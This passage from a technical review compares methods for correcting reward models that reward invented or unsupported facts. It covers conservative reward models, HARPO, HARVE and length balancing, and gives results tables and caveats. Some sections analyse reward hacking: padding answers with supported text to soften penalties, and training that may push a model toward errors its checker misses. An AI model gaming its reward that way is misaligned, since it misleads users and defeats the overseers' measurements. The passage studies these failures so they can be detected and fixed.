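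| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Then RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Then RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Both RL-trained models wrote about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward wrote far fewer false ones. The reward formula helps explain why overrating a fact's probability does more harm than underrating it. A fact with probability p of being true is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.6. If p is 0.4, the fact is worth −1, but a reward model that estimates p at 0.7 gives it +0.5 and so encourages invention. Underrating a fact instead leads the trained model to omit a true detail.

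The explanation may be incomplete, because the two reward models differ in more than their treatment of unfamiliar subjects. The conservative one also learned from responses much closer to those it had to score during training. Learning from closer responses was enough to improve ranking in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, which did not involve familiarity, so it is unclear why the recipe works. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so any systematic mistakes it makes would favour the method. The experiment dates from 2024 and used one 7-billion-parameter model.

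Average rewards are not enough to diagnose the problem in another reward model, because adding the same bonus to every response about an obscure subject doesn't change their order. Overrating changes a ranking only when one response is overrated more than the other, typically the one with more unfamiliar detail. A test should therefore pair a short, accurate answer with a longer one that contains invented details, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If the model prefers the accurate answer less often as the subjects become more obscure, while the length difference stays the same, familiarity is a likely cause.

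### One score for a long answer

A long answer with one invented sentence can deserve a fairly high score for the rest, and a scalar reward doesn't show which part was wrong. Researchers can measure the penalty for the invented sentence by deleting or correcting only the unsupported words and checking how much the score rises. Repeating this with more supported text around the error shows whether the penalty shrinks as the answer gets longer.

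HARPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2026, replaces the single number with a generative reward model that writes out the unsupported spans. They trained it from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on human-labelled summaries and answers from RAGTruth. The reward is 0 for an output in an invalid format, 1 for a valid output with the wrong verdict on the response, and 1 plus the F1 for the marked spans if the output is valid and the verdict is right. They also trained the same model to compare the writing quality of two responses.

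Training on both verdicts and span labels gives an F1 of 78.1% for deciding whether a response contains unsupported content, against 74.6% for Qwen3-4B before training. (The precision and recall printed for the untrained model imply an F1 of 69.4%, so one of the three figures is probably a misprint.) Training on verdicts alone gives 77.4%, so the span labels hardly improved the verdict. They helped more with marking the unsupported spans, where F1 rose from 37.3% before training to 44.4% with verdicts alone and 50.4% with both.

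When this reward model trains a language model, the reward for a response y with marked spans Ŝ is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{writing reward} & \text{if nothing is marked} \\ -\,|\hat S|/|y| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the bars denote length. Good writing earns nothing unless the response passes the support check. An answer of 1,000 characters with 40 marked gets −0.04, and the same answer without the error gets at least 1, if the writing reward is never negative. One small error therefore costs a great deal even in a long answer. Among answers that all contain an error, however, padding still pays. Doubling the length with supported text changes −0.04 to −0.02. That is a tiny difference in raw reward, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so if every response in a group has an error, such differences become the whole training signal.

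The table below shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns give the share of responses that the reward model marked as containing unsupported content, and the last two give scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Training reward | Summaries | Answers from documents | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
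| Support only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

Rewarding only writing quality more than tripled the share of summaries with unsupported content. HARPO avoided this and still improved the writing, partly because of its conditional reward and partly because it starts with mostly creative tasks and moves gradually to tasks with sources. With the same reward but a random order of tasks, 4.1% of summaries had unsupported content, slightly worse than with a simple average of the two rewards. With the order reversed, the share was 9.6%, higher than before training.

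The support figures are the weakest part of the evidence because the reward model used in training also produced them. It missed 39% of the RAGTruth summaries that human annotators had marked as containing unsupported content. If training pushed the language model towards unsupported content that the reward model misses, the measured rate would still fall. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same model for training and measurement, and they ran each experiment once. A human check of a few hundred summaries from before and after training would be much stronger evidence.

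### Costs, and which corrections have been through training

HARVE requires the fewest resources of the corrections. It needs about 20 labelled pairs for each fault and no training, but it works only on scalar reward models whose weights are available. Balancing lengths also takes little computing time. Franzone and colleagues needed about 3 GPU-hours to rewrite 940 training pairs and about 1.5 GPU-hours for each training run of Ministral-8B. The bigger drawback is that rewriting can change what a pair tests.

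RAGferee needs only a few thousand pairs, but someone has to generate and label the answers first. Coman and colleagues did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgements. A conservative reward model needs fact-checked responses from its own underlying model, so a developer who changes that model has to collect new ones. HARPO takes the most compute to run, since its reward model writes text for every response it scores. It also needs human span labels, which take much longer to produce than a verdict on the whole response.

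| Correction | Tested on comparison pairs | Tested by training a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AttnRM | yes, on general preferences | yes, but not for faithfulness |
| RAGferee | yes | no |
| Length-balanced pairs | yes, mainly on rewritten ones | no |
| HARVE | yes | no |
| Conservative reward model | no, only average rewards | yes, with gains in factual precision |
| HARPO | only on general preferences | yes, with its own reward model as the judge |

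RAGferee, length balancing and HARVE have therefore been tested only on fixed pairs. In RLHF, the language model would keep adapting to any errors the corrected reward model still makes. HARVE is the most exposed because it changes how the reward model responds to only a few directions, which were estimated from old answers, and RLHF may lead the language model to exploit others. A developer using any of these methods should train a language model against the corrected reward, collect new pairs from that model and its base model, and test for the original fault again on those pairs.
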